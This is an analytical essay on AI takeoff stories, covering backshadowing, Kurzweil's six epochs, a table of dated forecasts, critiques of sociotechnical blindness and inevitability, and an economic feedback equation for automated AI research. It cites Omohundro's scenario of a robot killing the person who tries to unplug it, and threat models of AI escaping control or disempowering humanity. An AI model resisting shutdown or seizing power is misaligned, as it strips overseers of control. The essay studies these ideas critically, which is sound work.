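Altman recalled that ten years earlier the idea had seemed very improbable, something he and his colleagues brought up at lunch without being serious, so he did not tell the past as if it had all led up to the present. His 2025 essay also contains ordinary, checkable forecasts. He expected that 2026 would likely bring systems able to work out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. The newsletter Telling the Future reported in September 2026 that, according to OpenAI, one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof holds up, the first forecast came true, but that would not settle whether a takeoff had started.

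### Shadows cast backwards

The critic Michael André Bernstein examined this kind of hindsight in *Foregone Conclusions*, which deals with accounts of European Jewish life before the Holocaust. He coined "backshadowing" for telling an earlier time as if its outcome had already been visible. The narrator and the reader know how things ended, and they judge the people of the time "as though they *should have known* what was to come," in the definition that Roy Arthur Swanson quotes in his review of the book. Bernstein's first example is a biography of Franz Kafka that mentions the birth of Kafka's sister and, immediately afterward, the birth of Adolf Hitler in an Austrian town that year, a connection nobody in the Kafka household could have made.

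The alternative is sideshadowing, a term Bernstein took from Gary Saul Morson's *Narrative and Freedom*. On this view, understanding an event requires grasping what else might have happened. Bernstein's model is Robert Musil's novel *The Man Without Qualities*, whose characters live on the eve of the First World War. Musil and his readers know the war is coming, but the characters do not, and Musil leaves them all the futures they thought they had, of which war is only one.

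Takeoff stories rely on backshadowing, which is treating earlier events as signs of a later outcome, but here the outcome has not happened. The teller imagines looking back from 2035 or 2045 and finds the signs in today's news. This works in a novel because the author has already written the ending and planted the clues, but no one has written an ending for the 2020s or planted clues to it.

Altman's essay has a mild example. To make his expectations for 2030 sound less crazy, he asks readers to imagine being told in 2020 that something close to AGI would exist by 2025. By his account, that surprising prediction came roughly true, so the next one deserves a hearing. A sideshadowing writer would add the other predictions that sounded crazy in 2020 and turned out to be wrong. Without them, a reader can't tell whether sounding crazy distinguishes good forecasts from other forecasts.

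Henry Farrell, a political scientist, thinks this habit defines a whole genre. In Programmable Mutter's *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, he argues that much writing about AI reverses the arrow of time. People normally think of the past as fixed and the future as open, but this writing treats the future as fixed, or at least narrowed to whether people will master the machines or be mastered by them. The present then matters only as a step toward one outcome or the other, and any concern that does not change the odds between them looks irrelevant. Farrell calls *AI 2027* a fine example. The scenario does fit his description, since a single vote separates its two endings, although *AI 2027* says that its first ending was written by working forward from trends.

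Farrell objects to using thought experiments beyond their proper purpose. He considers them helpful for thinking about unknowns, but still only "moderately disciplined guesswork" and a poor basis for rebuilding society. His claim that people cannot make even limited, hedged predictions about AI is weaker, because people do make them, and some are good enough to grade. It is also normal for a possible future to explain something in the present. A town builds a levee because a flood may come. It goes wrong only if it starts to treat every wet spring as the beginning of that flood.

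The philosopher Alfred Nordmann found the same move inside single sentences. In *If and Then* (2007), a critique of speculative writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, he described a sentence that begins by supposing a technology might be possible and ends by demanding that people deal with its consequences now. The second half treats the supposition as a fact. "If machines learn to design better machines, then we must decide who will control them" has this form, and its second half sounds urgent however unlikely the first half is. Nordmann worried partly that imaginary technologies take up time ethicists could spend on the ones people already use.

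The obvious reply to Nordmann is that prudent people prepare for things that may not happen. A homeowner buys fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down. But she pays a premium in proportion to how likely she thinks a fire is, not the price of a new house. Nordmann's criticism therefore applies to a writer who mentions once that a takeoff is only a possibility and then reasons as if it were a fact, but not to one who says that a takeoff has a 10 percent chance and is worth some precautions for that reason.

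### Kurzweil's six epochs

No takeoff story gives the present a grander prehistory than that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs:

1. Physics and chemistry, in which atoms and molecules hold information.
2. Biology and DNA.
3. Brains.
4. Technology.
5. The merger of human technology with human intelligence.
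6. The universe wakes up, as intelligence spreads outward and turns matter and energy into the best possible computer.

The reader lives near the end of the fourth epoch. The singularity, which Kurzweil dates to 2045, begins the fifth.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns drives the sequence. Fisher and Severini (2025) explain it in *Making AI Inevitable*. Kurzweil agrees that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau. But as one technology levels off, people find another that starts where it ended and climbs faster, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Together, these "cascades" of S-curves form one exponential curve. Kurzweil began with computer hardware, then extended the curve back through the evolution of brains and the origin of life to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang.

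The names of the epochs work like narrative sentences. An Ideal Chronicler living half a billion years ago would have recorded some animals with nerve cells bunched at one end. Calling this the start of the epoch of brains requires knowing that brains would matter later, and calling it the third of six requires knowing about the three after it. The milestones on Kurzweil's curve also have a selection problem. People chose them looking back from the present, and people tend to choose events that led to themselves and to distinguish recent events more finely than remote ones. A list made this way will show milestones crowding toward the present no matter when someone makes it.

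Theodore Modis, whose research on complexity supplied much of Kurzweil's data, has disputed the conclusion for years. He thinks that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit, so the overall curve is also an S-curve, and we are somewhere near its middle. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curve will take to level off.

It is hard to tell an exponential from an S-curve using early data, because the standard S-curve, the logistic, looks almost exactly like an exponential at first. When the logistic has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, it is only 1 percent below the exponential. At 10 percent of the ceiling the gap is 10 percent, which is easy to miss in untidy historical data. The difference becomes plain only around the halfway mark, where the logistic is half as high as the exponential. So a person who fits a curve early on learns the growth rate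 but almost nothing about the ceiling.

Skeptics who favor S-curves can be wrong for the same reason. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 percent and still rising.

Kurzweil also writes of a "knee" in the curve, where nearly flat growth turns almost vertical. An exponential curve has no such point. On a chart that runs from 1900 to 2000, the bend appears to come in the 1990s, and if the same chart is extended to 2050, it moves to the 2040s. Kurzweil could answer that the growth rate itself is growing, which would at least make growth faster now than in the past. But that is the claim in dispute, and the look of a chart cannot establish it.

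Stories in which history moves through numbered stages, with the reader living close to the last great change, are much older than computers. In the twelfth century the Calabrian abbot Joachim of Fiore divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. The first was an age of law, the second was an age of the gospel and the church, and in the third, which was close at hand, people would understand spiritual truths directly. Joachim matched the people and events of the first age with those of the second, and used the pattern to predict what was still to come. His followers dated the start of the third age to 1260 by allowing thirty years for each of the 42 generations between Abraham and Christ in the Gospel of Matthew. The Franciscan chronicler Salimbene, who had been one of them, wrote that after 1260 he gave up the doctrine and resolved to believe only what he saw.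 Kurzweil's critics often accuse him of preaching, and he hasn't always discouraged them. When asked in a documentary whether God exists, he said, "Not yet." But his story resembles Joachim's only in form, because he took his numbers from things like the price of computing, which other people can look up and dispute, rather than from scripture.

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society transformationalists, and they use Kurzweil to distinguish strong ones from weak ones. Strong transformationalists consider the transformation inevitable. Kurzweil calls it "destiny." Vinge, in his 1983 magazine piece, was more certain that the singularity would come than about how it would happen, and wrote that the process could not yet be predicted and was not important. Fisher and Severini also count Altman as a strong transformationalist because he wrote in 2021 of an "unstoppable"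 future. Weak transformationalists consider the change likely but conditional. Bostrom, in a 2009 paper, wrote that it requires current trends in technology to continue and superintelligence to be feasible.

This distinction affects how a writer describes the present. Someone who gives a takeoff a 60 percent chance also gives something else a 40 percent chance, and should tell the reader what that might be. Stating a probability is therefore a form of sideshadowing, because it leaves room for other futures. A strong transformationalist, who treats takeoff as certain, has no need to describe alternatives.

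Fisher and Severini suspect, however, that the weak position borrows from the strong one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relies on surveys in which experts estimated when human-level AI would arrive, rather than on Kurzweil's curves. In the more recent survey, only 31 percent of those invited replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized. If many of these people had absorbed the singularity story, the median estimate is the old conviction in a more respectable form. This is plausible, but Fisher and Severini do not show what the respondents had read or why they answered as they did. Their argument gives a reason to distrust the surveys, but it does not show whether a better sample would have produced an earlier or later date.

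### The record of dated forecasts

Most claims about a coming takeoff are too vague to be proved wrong. A few writers have given dates, which makes their claims easier to criticize but also more useful.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1909 | Thought reaches its limit in 1921, or in about 2025 if the last phase began later | Missed on both dates |
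| Good | 1965 | More likely than not, an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years; the event itself between 2005 and 2030 | First part disputed; second part open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A working model of the human brain by the mid-2020s | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Computers that pass the Turing test by 2029 | Open; depends on how strict the test is |
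| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | AI that writes code better than any person in March 2027, superintelligence by the end of that year | Open; behind the predicted pace in 2025 |

Adams, an American historian and the great-grandson of the second president, was extrapolating from world coal output, which had doubled roughly every ten years in the later nineteenth century. He generalized this into a "Law of Acceleration" that also covered thought. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909) he supposed that each phase of history lasts only the square root of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last about seventeen and a half, to 1917, and the next about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams added that the mechanical phase might have another century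 to go. The phases would then last 400 years, 20 years and about four and a half years, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

Changing one judgment about when a phase ended moved Adams's date by more than a century, though the formula stayed the same. Calling Adams a prophet because Altman announced the takeoff in 2025 would be a clear case of backshadowing, since it leaves out Adams's other date, 1921.

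Good's wrong prediction is less embarrassing because he called it "more likely than not." If he meant 60 percent, he allowed a 40 percent chance that he was wrong.

Vinge's forecast is hard to score because he predicted the "technological means" of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and whether those means existed in 2023 depends on what people later build with them. Telling the Future treats the thirty years as having just run out. But if the chips and training methods of 2023 lead to superintelligence in 2029, somebody will say that Vinge was right. His forecast is therefore another narrative sentence, and only its outer limit of 2030 gives it a date at which it can fail.

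We can learn more about Kurzweil's story from the forecast he missed than from the two that are still open. He thought the best way to build an intelligent machine was to first understand the brain by scanning it in ever finer detail. Today's leading systems came instead from training large networks on huge amounts of text and other data. He also expected new hardware, most likely carbon nanotubes, to replace silicon chips after about 2020, but AI companies still buy silicon. If machines pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, he will have been right about the date but wrong about how it happened, so the result will only weakly support a law that is supposed to explain why.

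Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025 with what happened. Quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer that the scenario placed in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028. Superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to the spring of 2029.

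Such a delay would seem small to anyone who had expected nothing of the kind this century, but large to a government that had planned around the scenario's dates. The grade also covers the least distinctive part of the story. In 2025, people still did nearly all the research, both in the scenario and in reality, so the year's results test how well the forecasters extrapolated existing trends. They provide little evidence about the part that makes it a takeoff story, in which AI speeds up AI research and the trends accelerate. The forecasters deserve credit for grading themselves in public, but a grade from someone with no stake in the result would carry more weight.

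Defenders of current forecasts can reasonably reply that they have evidence earlier forecasters lacked. Good had no thinking machine to measure and Adams had only coal, but a forecaster in 2026 can point to systems that exist. *Telling the Future* cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its own models wrote 80 percent of its new code in May. Earlier failures do not refute a forecast that rests on new evidence. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, which collects a century of predictions that technology was about to destroy civilization, also allows that each prediction has its own reasoning and that readers should judge it separately from the trend.

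Palladium's history also shows that a failed forecast can be partly right. After the First World War, writers across the West expected ever more powerful weapons to end civilization. Some foresaw the bombing of cities, though they overestimated what it would achieve. The fear helped produce the League of Nations and a treaty that limited the building of warships. When people act on a warning and it doesn't come true, that doesn't prove the warning was foolish. The track record of extinction forecasts is also bound to look bad, because if one were correct, nobody would be left to record it.

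Every predicted date that has clearly passed was too early, which is a reason to move the remaining dates later or at least widen the range. The misses in the table are too few to give a failure rate, and they aren't independent, because the forecasters had mostly read one another or drawn on the same trends. Intelligent people have felt that they were on the edge of the great change since at least 1909, so that feeling is no evidence that the change is near.

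Measurements alone don't justify a forecast either. Adams's coal figures were sound, but he had no reason to think that tons of coal measured the progress of thought. A forecaster who cites lines of code written by machines likewise has to show that the figure measures something a takeoff would need.

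## The criticism that human decisions disappear, and studies of the literature

Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045, but nobody in his forecast has to approve a budget or pour the concrete for a chip factory before then. Since about 2017, ethicists and social scientists have criticized takeoff stories for leaving such people out. The critics differ in emphasis, but their points fit together into one argument:

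1. Every step toward a takeoff requires people to decide something, such as what to pay for, what to build, what to connect it to and whether to keep it running.
2. Takeoff stories leave these decisions out, or describe them as things the technology does.
3. People who do not see a decision do not ask who made it or whether it could have gone differently.
4. Takeoff stories therefore make a takeoff look more inevitable than it is, which helps the people who are making the decisions.

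Critics have mostly supported this argument by analyzing concepts and reading texts. These methods can show that a decision exists and that a story omits it, but not how the omission affects readers or who profits from it.

### Sociotechnical blindness

Deborah Johnson, an ethicist of technology, and Mario Verdicchio, a computer scientist, named this omission "sociotechnical blindness" in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017). They defined it as blindness to all the people involved in AI systems and all the decisions needed to make them.

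Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish a program and the machine it runs on from an AI system, which also includes the people and institutions that give the program something to do. A trading program has no effect until somebody installs it at a stock exchange, where there are companies whose shares it can buy and people who accept its output as a purchase. In a shorter essay, *AI Anxiety*, they use this distinction against Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They compare an AI that carries on without human beings to a global stock exchange where bots keep trading after nobody wants money any more and there are no companies behind the shares.

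The comparison fits stock exchanges better than it fits Bostrom's machine. A share has value only because people agree that it does, whereas a power station would deliver the same current to robots as to people. Writers such as Moravec also addressed maintenance by supposing that machines would take it over, and whether machines could do so is an engineering question.

The argument about decisions is more persuasive. To get from present AI to anything like superintelligence, people will have to decide what research to fund, what to put into the programs, what hardware to build, where to install it and who will oversee it. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that "no future development is inevitable simply from the nature of computation." That is right, but a development could still be inevitable for other reasons. Vinge thought human competition made the singularity inevitable, so he could have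 accepted their conclusion.

It also matters how often people have to decide. According to the 2017 paper, people play an essential role at every stage of designing and deploying an AI system. *AI Anxiety* makes the weaker claim that human decisions will become more distant from what the machines do, but that people will have taken part "at one point or another." Good's argument already meets that condition, because people build the first machine. One decision at the start is enough to make somebody responsible for a takeoff, but people can stop it only if they still have decisions to make after the danger becomes visible.

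### Who put the knife in the robot's hand?

Johnson and Verdicchio also blame the word "autonomous" for much of the fear of AI. If a trading program has to buy shares in the best company available and two companies tie, it can ask its user which one to buy, or it can pick one itself, alphabetically or at random. The program that picks is more autonomous, in the sense that it selects an action while running, using the data it receives, without asking anyone. A person's autonomy is the capacity to choose freely, which is why we hold people to rules and laws. The trading program has no such capacity, but readers who hear that a machine is autonomous may imagine that it has a will and interests of its own.

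Their main example is a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills the person who tries to unplug it because nothing in its goal of playing chess counts against murder. Johnson and Verdicchio ask who put the knife in the robot's hand. To stab somebody, the robot would need an arm, sensors and instructions for using them, which only its designers could provide, either directly or through training. They argue that even a machine that learns stays within the limits of its program and its body. A Roomba robot vacuum takes unpredictable paths across the floor but will never climb the walls, and a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter learned racial slurs from users but not how to use internet banking.

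That reassurance has weakened since 2017. The limits that Johnson and Verdicchio describe still exist, but they exclude much less. An AI agent that can use a web browser can open a bank's website, even though nobody wrote it an instruction for banking. Its developers trained a general ability and connected it to a general tool, and together these allow more actions than anyone could list in advance. Omohundro's scenario also requires a machine that searches for ways to reach its goal, and a goal that leaves out something people care about, but it doesn't require the robot to have free will.

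Johnson and Verdicchio's point about responsibility has held up better, because somebody decided to give the agent a browser. They apply it to an example from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in which a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for something nobody could foresee. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that designers who made the dog able to gallop and built it to save power should also have built it to avoid obstacles.

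*AI Anxiety* concedes that AI can escape human control if people release systems without adequate limits, and that switching such systems off will become more disruptive as people come to depend on them. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore advise readers to "follow the humans." Their concession brings them close to many of the people they criticize, who also fear that somebody will release a machine nobody can control. The two sides mostly disagree about where to direct that fear.

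### Enchanted determinism

The people who build a system can also be overlooked because the system seems too mysterious for anyone to answer for. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) studies how people talk about deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. A layered network finds patterns in large amounts of data, whereas older programs followed rules written by experts. The results are often accurate, but even specialists cannot fully explain why, and some describe it in terms of magic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "still a kind of magic," and François Chollet, then at Google, described some of the field's trial-and-error methods as "folklore and magic spells."

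Campolo and Crawford call this way of talking enchanted determinism. It presents deep learning as magical, and thus beyond present science, but also as deterministic, because the systems supposedly detect patterns that reveal people's identities, emotions and character. These two ideas would normally exclude each other. The sociologist Max Weber thought that modern people had given up belief in mysterious forces because they trusted that calculation could, in principle, master everything. Deep learning is calculation, yet its own experts find it mysterious. People rely on it because it is accurate, and its makers are harder to hold accountable for the results because it seems mysterious.

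Campolo and Crawford took their cases from game-playing programs, inputs altered to fool a classifier, and attempts to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. None of these is a takeoff story, but some takeoff stories, such as Vinge's 1983 magazine piece, combine certainty and mystery in the same way. When a writer presents the outcome as certain but leaves the steps vague, readers have no specific step to point to and ask who takes it.

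Still, a developer who admits to not understanding a system is not necessarily evading responsibility. A drug company has to test a drug before selling it, even if it does not know why the drug works. Many people who warn about AI cite the lack of understanding as a reason for stricter rules. Campolo and Crawford say that the talk of magic is more than marketing hype, and that the field's critics use it too. In the law article *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) describe the critique more pointedly, as a critique of the strategic use of magic to avoid legal or moral responsibility. A strategy requires an intention, which is harder to show than an effect. Russell, for example, was explaining that the theory was incomplete.

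### Who gains from inevitability

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the political version of the criticism. In his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, December 2025), he argues that talk of inevitability transfers authority to the companies that build the systems.

O'Sullivan calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability," and writes that when technology executives say we can't stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." In his account, it begins with the often-repeated prediction that AGI will arrive in five to twenty years, which is soon enough to justify large investments now but far enough away that nobody has to answer for the prediction yet. Investors put their money into AGI, young researchers follow the money, and governments postpone rules that might handicap their own companies. Other kinds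 of AI research run short of funds, so the future begins to resemble the prediction. Once people accept that AGI is coming, they ask only who should build it, not whether anyone should, and the companies offer themselves as the responsible choice.

His best example is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candor. Many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman soon returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The episode shows how few people make the important decisions at a leading AI company. It is weaker evidence for the claim about inevitability, because Microsoft had influence as OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing, and would have had it whatever anyone believed about the future.

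O'Sullivan's remarks on law fit his theory less well. He says the story of superintelligence helps companies get minimal regulation, but he also complains that lawmakers concentrate on the most advanced models. One of his examples is a 2023 American executive order that placed its heaviest duties on the developers of those models. Companies that wanted minimal regulation had little to gain from the order, and President Trump had revoked it almost a year before the essay appeared.

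O'Sullivan describes superintelligence as speculative fiction, but if he is right that money and talent are moving toward it because people expect it, then their expectation makes it more likely, as in a self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone who accepts his account therefore has an additional reason to prepare for a takeoff. His history also contains a small case of backshadowing. He credits von Neumann with the idea that machines would one day improve their own design, but that idea appears in Good's paper, not in the conversation Ulam remembered.

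O'Sullivan writes that the whole business is really about profit. Even if he is right about the motives, a speaker's interest does not make a claim false. Turing and Good told much the same story as Altman, and they had no company to finance. Critics have interests too. Johnson and Verdicchio, for example, open their 2017 paper with the worry that public fear might impede AI research. Interest becomes important when listeners have to take a speaker's word, as when a company reports what an unreleased model can do and nobody outside can examine it. Listeners should then ask for outside confirmation.

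O'Sullivan grants that abstract reasoning about superintelligence clarified questions of control and long-term risk. He says he objects to what happens to such ideas in politics and business.

### Eighty-one papers

While O'Sullivan chose his own examples, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) tried to examine a whole literature in *AI going rogue?*. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for work that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. The search found 233 records, 45 of which were duplicates. They read the abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110 papers for a full reading. During that reading they dropped 29 papers that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three authors read each of the remaining 81.

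They had three research questions:

1. How do the papers define AI, and how do they connect it to existential risk?
2. How do they treat time, probability and plausibility?
3. Which material, institutional, economic and social conditions do they discuss?

They found that many papers define AI as a competitor that will outdo human beings, and that a considerable share include consciousness, sentience or some other mental state in their definitions without showing how a machine would acquire it. They also found estimates of timing and probability throughout the literature. One author put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 percent.

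The finding most relevant to the criticism is that almost none of the papers discussed the conditions AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, training data, server farms and the political climate. Most treated AI as an agent that develops by itself. Bareis and colleagues name a few exceptions. The philosopher David Thorstad points to physical limits on chips and to the declining productivity of research. Leggett compares an uncontrollable AI to the corporate market economy, which already pursues a single goal and manipulates people to reach it. The 81 papers also include one by Johnson and Verdicchio, who are among the critics.

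This is the most systematic evidence that the decisions are missing, but it has several weaknesses. "Almost none" is imprecise, and Bareis and colleagues do not report how many papers mentioned chips or investors, or how often two readers of the same paper agreed. Their readings are also interpretive. They describe some of the writers' convictions as "quasi-messianic," a judgment that other readers might not share. They also suggest that the omissions involve "strategic ignorance," meaning that writers ignore what would complicate their projections. But a text seldom shows why something is missing, and a philosopher may leave out the chip industry simply because they know nothing about it.

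The choice of databases matters even more, because the search excluded books, reports and blogs, where most takeoff stories appear. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that such publications dominate the debate, and they suspect that many critics also publish outside the two databases. The search ended half a year before *AI 2027* came out. That scenario would have counted against their main finding, because it includes computing budgets, export controls, spies, share prices and approval ratings. Aschenbrenner's essay also gives the state a large role. The most widely read recent stories seem to cover material conditions better than the academic papers do, though they still give little space to the decision to automate AI research.

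Bareis and colleagues also object to the probabilities, which in their view make the forecasts seem precise and give authors the standing of experts. The objection is fair for some of the numbers, since there are no past takeoffs from which to calculate a frequency. But an author who states a probability at least allows that the future could go differently.

Omitting a condition is also different from denying it. Any explanation leaves out most of what made an event possible. A report on a house fire can omit the oxygen in the air, because readers know it was there and nobody could have removed it. But if the report omits the arsonist, readers will take the fire for an accident. An omission misleads when the missing item could easily have been different, the outcome depended on it, and readers would not supply it themselves.

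By this standard, a paper on whether a superintelligent machine would share human values does not need to mention investors, because its conclusion would be the same however the machine was financed. Investors do matter to a paper that predicts a date, since a fall in investment would change the date. The philosopher Leonard Dung, one of the 81, argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. That conclusion depends on what companies and governments do before then. Bareis and colleagues did not separate the papers whose conclusions depend on such decisions from the rest, so their review cannot show how many of the omissions were faults.

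A takeoff story can acknowledge the missing people briefly, as Chalmers does with the phrase "absent defeaters." A reader can test any such story by adding the missing decisions in a sentence such as "investors keep paying for ten years, and no government stops them." If the ending still seems as likely as before, the omission did no harm.

### Three manifestos

*AI going rogue?* covers many texts rather broadly. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only three for *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a paper for a conference on AI, ethics and society, but asked the same questions of each. They chose each text to represent a different camp. *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who fear extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The research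 philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with communities that AI systems have harmed or ignored, represents critics of the industry.

They asked what future each text describes, whom it presents as winners and losers, what role it gives to science and technology, and whether people can change the course of events. The three texts overlapped in how they treated the last question.

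| Text | Where AI is heading by default | Who can change or secure the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence disempowers or kills humanity | Governments acting together, with an "off switch" for development |
| Andreessen | Free markets and technology bring abundance | Entrepreneurs, provided that regulators stay out of the way |
| DAIR | AI reinforces existing inequalities | The communities affected, who may also refuse a technology |

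Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as settled unless people adopt its own remedy. This conclusion is useful because it applies to the critics as well. DAIR rejects the idea that technology follows its own course, but Oldenburg and Papyshev read it as adopting a social determinism instead, in which AI must serve the powerful until somebody redistributes power.

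"Determinism" may be too strong a word for this. A passenger who shouts that the bus will go over the cliff unless the driver brakes is not a determinist, since shouting would be pointless if the driver could do nothing. MIRI's text is a warning of this kind, as are many takeoff stories, including *AI 2027*. Their tellers want to provoke the decisions that critics say the stories hide. Johnson and Verdicchio also allow for this when they say that such scenarios could be taken as cautionary tales about how not to design AI.

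But a warning that demands one decision can still draw attention away from the earlier decisions that led to the danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they describe how these stories make everything depend on one critical moment and one remedy. Farrell made a similar complaint about thought experiments. MIRI's choice between a worldwide halt and extinction leaves out many smaller measures, such as rules for testing, liability or limits on particular uses. MIRI would reply that the smaller measures are not enough. That may be true, but showing it requires an argument about each measure.

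Oldenburg and Papyshev studied only three texts and call their study a snapshot. They deliberately chose manifestos, which don't usually list alternatives. A technical report from any of the camps might have read quite differently.

The title of their paper also overstates the evidence. They compare the three texts with laws and policies in the European Union, Britain, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China, and find similar assumptions. The American order of 2023, for example, imposed duties on developers whose models had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, as if more computing always meant more danger. But officials might choose such a threshold because computing is easy to measure, without having read anything about superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how the ideas reach policymakers, and that finding out would require interviewing the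 people involved.

### AI as normal technology

One response to the criticism that takeoff stories leave out human decisions is to tell a story about the same technology that includes them. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) did this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool rather than a new species with plans of its own. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it.

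The prediction depends on separating what a model can do from what people do with it. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Some people adopt the product early and use it to make simple apps. Finally, people adapt to it, and software tailored to each individual might become ordinary. A test of the model covers only the first stage and does not show whether anyone will find the product useful. At each later stage, people have to redesign, buy, learn or reorganize something, so the effects on society arrive gradually.

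Narayanan and Kapoor also separate rising capability from loss of control. They place a step between the two, at which an AI system gains power over things in the world. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can withhold that power. The blog post *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies this as the central disagreement with *AI 2027*. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor see no need for drastic policies or technical breakthroughs because they expect people to be able to stay in control. They recommend that governments reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to accidents and misuse.

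This story answers the criticism well, since somebody has to act at every stage. It also makes assumptions, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to have defended all of them. They explain in a note to readers in *AI as Normal Technology* that the essay states a worldview and does not try to answer every counterargument. They published a companion guide in September 2025 and plan to expand the essay into a book, according to its online version.

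One assumption is that the past is a good guide to how fast people will adopt AI. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start is compatible with both stories. Kurzweil also extrapolated from the history of technology, and he predicted the singularity. Electricity and the internet are more relevant to AI than the origin of life is, but they are still two selected cases, and neither technology could do research.

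Another assumption is that the obstacles will stay in place. Some are physical or organizational, such as the time it takes to retrain a workforce, but others are rules that governments can waive. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China create special economic zones without much of the usual red tape because each fears losing to the other. The speed of adoption therefore depends partly on what governments decide, and a story that treats it as a fixed property of society also leaves out human decisions.

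The prediction also relies on people using the control they have. Narayanan and Kapoor can show that somebody could refuse to connect an AI system to a power grid or a bank account, but the people who could refuse may profit from agreeing. Johnson and Verdicchio observed in *AI Anxiety* that human beings are not a single group with common interests. The assurance that "people" will stay in control leaves open which people, and those who would bear the risk may have no say.

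Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is strongest for hospitals, schools and ordinary companies, whereas a takeoff would begin inside an AI laboratory. A laboratory that uses its own model to do AI research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, is the inventor, manufacturer and customer, so it does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt the product. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit the laboratory's income and eventually its supply of chips. Whether it would also slow the research depends on how much progress the laboratory can make through better ideas when its computing power grows slowly or not at all.

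## What formal models need for a takeoff

Suppose an AI laboratory stops buying chips and hands all its research over to its own models. Its software might then improve faster and faster, or each improvement might take longer than the last. Economists who study technological progress have an equation that distinguishes these two outcomes, but nobody has measured its few terms well.

### The feedback equation

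The economist Charles Jones published the basic version in 1995 to describe research by people. If AI systems do the research, it becomes:

growth rate of S = k × (S × C)^λ × S^(−β)

- S is the quality of the AI software. Software that does the same work with half the computing power counts as twice as good.
- C is the computing power available for research.
- S × C is research effort. A laboratory can run twice as many automated researchers if it doubles its chips, or if each researcher needs half as much computing.
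- λ (lambda) is the effect of more effort on the pace of research. At λ = 1, twice the effort doubles the pace. Economists usually expect less than that, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.
- k sets the starting speed.

S appears twice because better software has two opposite effects. When S doubles, research effort doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But researchers have also used up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β is above 1.

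Economists call this ratio the returns to research. It is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the cumulative research effort behind it doubles. Each doubling of S doubles the effort, so the loop accelerates only if that effort yields more than one further doubling of S. The ratio measures the diminishing returns that Chalmers worried about.

For example, suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes just over a month. If λ is 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long, and the tenth takes about 14 months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

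| λ | Computing power | Returns to research | First doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | C | 1.2 | 4 months | about 23 months |
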